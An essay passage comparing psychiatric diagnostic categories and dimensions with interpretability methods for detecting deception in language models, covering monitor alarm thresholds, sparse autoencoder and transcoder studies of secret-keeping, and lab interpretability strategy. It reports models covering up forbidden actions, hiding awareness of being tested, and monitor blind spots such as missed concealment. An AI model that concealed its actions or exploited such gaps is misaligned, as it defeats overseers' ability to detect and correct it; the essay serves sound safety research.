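*Clinical Features of Psychotic Disorders* (2020) compared categories and dimensions in the same 934 patients, all from the psychosis units of McLean Hospital in the United States. Research staff interviewed them, rated their symptoms on three standard scales and made DSM-IV diagnoses. Factor analysis of the ratings gave four dimensions: manic symptoms, depressive symptoms, positive symptoms such as hallucinations, and negative symptoms such as emotional withdrawal.

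The diagnoses overlapped so much that, for every pair of common diagnoses, many patients' symptom scores were closer to the average for the other diagnosis than to the average for their own.

The researchers then tried to predict which medications each patient was taking at discharge. The table shows whether adding each kind of information to the other significantly improved the prediction.

| Medication | Did dimensions add to diagnoses? | Did diagnoses add to dimensions? |
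|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics | Yes | No |
| Antidepressants | Yes | Yes |
| Mood stabilisers | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety medication | No | No |

For antipsychotics, the dimensions alone gave an AUROC of 0.72. With dimensions and diagnoses together, the AUROC was 0.81 for antidepressants and 0.82 for mood stabilisers. Among patients with the same symptom scores, the odds of receiving a mood stabiliser were 9.7 times as high for those with bipolar disorder as for those with schizophrenia (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 16.4).

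A bipolar diagnosis may add information because it reflects the patient's history. Someone who arrives at hospital depressed may have had a manic episode two years earlier, which a rating of current symptoms would not capture. Doctors may also prescribe mood stabilisers because the patient has a bipolar diagnosis. In that case, the result shows that the label influences doctors, but not that it helps them choose well, because the study measured prescriptions and did not track recovery.

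The researchers also built new categories by clustering patients on their four symptom scores. The main method gave seven clusters, stricter assumptions gave nine, and another method gave three. Adding the seven clusters to the scores did not significantly improve any of the predictions.

This is unsurprising, because the clusters came entirely from the scores. The same problem would arise if an engineer sorted transcripts into "concealment" and "fabrication" using only their feature strengths, because the labels would add no information to the strengths. Labels are more likely to add information if they draw on other evidence, such as the model's logs or its behaviour in earlier sessions.

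### A defence of categories

In Psychiatric Times' *Categories vs Dimensions* (2026), psychiatrist Ghaemi and psychotherapist Ruffalo defend some traditional categories and argue that researchers should choose between categories and dimensions separately for each condition. On their reading of the evidence, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, and borderline and antisocial personality disorder are categories, but the other personality disorders should become dimensions.

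They mainly criticize what they call the overlap fallacy, which is treating any overlap between two conditions as proof that they form a single dimension. Stomach ulcers and heart disease can both cause chest pain, but nobody thinks they are the same disease. Under their rule, two conditions are distinct categories if most of their traits differ, and a single dimension if most overlap.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo are right that overlap alone doesn't refute a category, and Kendell and Jablensky made the same point about cases that fall between the sexes. But Ghaemi and Ruffalo's rule conflates how many conditions there are with whether each has a natural boundary. Height and cholesterol differ in almost every way, yet both are dimensions. Similarly, showing that schizophrenia differs from bipolar disorder doesn't show a gap between schizophrenia and normal experience.

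Their argument from genetics has a similar weakness. They call both illnesses categorical because twin studies show them to be almost entirely genetic, but height is also highly heritable, and they list it as an example of a dimension. They also say the two illnesses share only about a third of their associated genes, whereas the genetic study of 14 disorders found that they share most of their genetic signal. The two figures may measure different things, so a count of shared traits depends heavily on what one counts.

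Their stronger objection is that HiTOP relies mainly on symptoms that occur together and gives less weight to genetics, biological tests and the course of an illness. Sparse autoencoder features have the same limitation, because the autoencoder's training takes no account of what the model does next or why.

### The next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association has published a plan for its next manual, but not the manual. In January 2026, WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reported that the association had set no strict timeline and wanted an online document it could update more easily. The plan proposed changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) described the new name as settled.

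According to the American Psychiatric Association, an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological findings, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many conditions. The psychiatrist Aftab explains in *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that diagnoses would have levels, so a clinician with little information could record a major category, such as psychosis, and one who knew more could record a specific diagnosis.

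The granularity would therefore depend partly on how much the clinician knows about the case. A safety team could work the same way. A monitor with access only to activations could report "possible deception", and an investigator could identify the kind of deception after reading the transcript and logs.

The committee keeps categories partly because "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options". Clinicians can make these categorical choices using information that isn't categorical, as they do when treating high blood pressure.

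Aftab also finds the committee's idea of a dimension underdeveloped and distinguishes three meanings of the word. In the loosest sense, a dimension is any score that adds up symptoms. In a stricter sense, the symptoms must statistically reflect one underlying quantity. In the strictest sense, as in HiTOP, that quantity must also be distinguishable from related ones. If an engineer adds up the strengths of twelve deception features, the total is a dimension only in the loosest sense until someone tests whether the features reflect one underlying quantity and whether it differs from related ones, such as secrecy.

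Another criticism, made in a May commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), is that the plan largely overlooks the main problem of whether the diagnoses are valid. Aftab suggests that the manual should at least show how much evidence supports each diagnosis, since schizophrenia has far more than some of the newer ones. Kendell and Jablensky recount that this idea was already being discussed at a planning conference in 2000. It would also suit feature dictionaries. A published entry for a deception feature could report how often the feature recurs in dictionaries trained with other seeds, how well labellers agree about it, and which known kinds of deception it misses.

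### From a score to a decision

Many diagnostic thresholds have no clear rationale. Aftab contrasts the cut-offs for high blood pressure, which doctors choose to manage the risk of heart disease, with the five-symptom requirement for depression. Spitzer reportedly explained that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

Decision theory offers a better method. Suppose a monitor gives a probability p that a transcript is deceptive. Raising an alarm is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring the transcript is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

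p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this becomes 20p > 1 − p, so the team should act whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. The rule doesn't require a natural gap at 5%, and it gives different thresholds for different actions. Sending a transcript to a reviewer takes little effort, so a low threshold makes sense. Stopping a model in the middle of a customer's work is more disruptive. If an unnecessary stop is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 75%.

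Engineers have to convert a feature's strength into a probability, and the conversion depends on how common deception is. Suppose the feature's strength follows a bell curve for each type of transcript, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for honest transcripts and 3 for deceptive ones. The table shows the strength at which each action becomes worthwhile.

| Action | Act when the probability exceeds | Score needed if 1 in 10 transcripts is deceptive | Score needed if 1 in 1,000 is deceptive |
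|---|---|---|---|
| Send to a reviewer | 4.8% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Stop the model | 75% | 2.6 | 4.2 |

If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, sending those that score above 2.8 to reviewers would catch about 58 of the deceptive ones, with about 250 false alarms. A cut-off of 1.2, chosen using test data in which a tenth of the transcripts were deceptive, would catch 96 but would also flag about 11,500 honest ones. The appropriate cut-off for the same feature therefore depends on how common deceptive transcripts are.

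If deception is a matter of degree, the team can replace "p × (cost of a miss)" with the average harm it expects from transcripts with a given score, and should act when that exceeds the expected harm from an unnecessary intervention. This works best if the monitor stores the original scores, so that a reviewer's alarm and an automatic stop can use different cut-offs.

Another practical reason to split a concept is that some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose two transcripts each have a 10% probability of being deceptive, but one may contain harmless flattery and the other may conceal sabotage. If missing the flattery is no worse than a false alarm, the team should ignore the first transcript. If missing the sabotage is 200 times as bad, the team should read the second. A single deception score would be the same for both transcripts. Separate scores for flattery and sabotage are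 therefore worth having if they lead to different actions, even if there is no natural boundary between the two.

### Finding a concept and watching for it

It is doubtful that a feature dictionary is the right tool for producing such scores. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations in which dictionaries did worse than simpler methods. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues used activations from Gemma 2 9B to train classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a dictionary's features did no better than those that used the raw activations, even when labelled examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

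Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods beat the dictionary, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Telling a model to mention a chosen concept, or training it further, also worked better than steering it with a feature.

Dictionaries are at a disadvantage in detection because they only approximately reconstruct the activations, so they lose some of the information a probe could use. The deception result in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, where features gave probes no clear advantage, fits this pattern.

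Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these evaluations tested dictionaries on the wrong kind of task, one where the researcher already knew which concept to look for. Dictionaries are more useful when the concept is unknown, because they provide a long but manageable list of candidates. Researchers have used them to find which properties of a headline attract readers, and which properties of a chatbot's answers human raters prefer. In the second case, they found that raters often favoured toxic answers in data used to train models.

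Narrow features are especially valuable for this kind of work. In one experiment, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this. With only a broad feature for animals, the researchers could not have told whether the model was representing that word.

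Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for monitoring. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label data for it directly and no longer need the feature. Suppose a deception feature misses every case of concealment because of absorption. A monitor that relies on the feature will miss those cases too, but a researcher who used it only to form a hypothesis about deception can still find them by reading more transcripts.

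Checking a hypothesis can expose a false lead, but it cannot reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no feature. Searching thousands of features also produces coincidences. If none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary were related to deception, about 164 would still pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers should therefore confirm each candidate on new transcripts.

Peng, Movva and colleagues don't rule out using dictionaries for known concepts, and they cite some recent successes. But their argument suggests that an engineer working on deception could search a dictionary's narrow features for unexpected ways in which a model misleads people, then define each one, label examples and train an ordinary probe to detect it. Matching a probe to a kind of lie has helped in some tests, though not reliably.

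### Changing a behaviour with a few features

Suppressing a behaviour may require only a few fairly broad features. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a word to keep secret and then asked for it. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce the calculation that part of a layer performs. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another.

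The researchers followed these connections by hand and collected 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the word. Ten of them were active in at least 55% of the 100 prompts. Reversing those ten made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it. Reversing just two of them, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the same effect, while reversing a pair from the other eight worked 45.8% of the time on average.

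Strengthening the features worked much less well. With all ten strengthened, 21% of the replies that had revealed the word now hid it, but half of those that had hidden it now revealed it. This suggests that the intervention partly disrupted the model instead of just making it more likely to hide the word. The study used only one steering strength and did not compare the features with a single direction found by a simpler method.

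Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because the user said to, so the two features are better described as controlling secrecy. Strengthening them might help prevent leaks of confidential information, but they worked worst when strengthened.

### What safety teams now ask of interpretability

The leading companies have become more interested in tools that help with immediate safety problems than in complete explanations of their models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes the change of direction by Google DeepMind's team. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The team had already given dictionaries a lower priority after the disappointing comparisons with simpler methods.

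Lindsey gives several reasons for the similar change at Anthropic. One is that models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside a model when it did so. The team also wants to predict how training will affect its models' alignment.

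Monitoring and investigation call for different granularity. A monitor processes many transcripts, so a few broad scores are enough if people or other models examine whatever it flags. An investigation starts with one incident and needs more detail. Investigators may want to know whether the model was hiding a mistake, protecting a secret or trying to satisfy a test, and the label "deception" doesn't distinguish between these.

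Anthropic has found it easier to translate a model's activations into text than to fully explain its mechanisms. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, staff examined the model with the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The resulting descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to identify the problem with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given such descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

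A description in words can be broad or narrow, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size in advance. But this flexibility makes scores harder to compare, because two descriptions may use different words for the same state or the same words for different states. A team that wants to count cases of concealment still has to define the term and check that readers apply it consistently. Anthropic uses tools of this kind as a basis for monitors in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

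Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary research on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which summarise a whole conversation turn instead of treating each token separately. Each feature therefore describes more text, which matters for deception because a misleading answer may contain no single misleading word.
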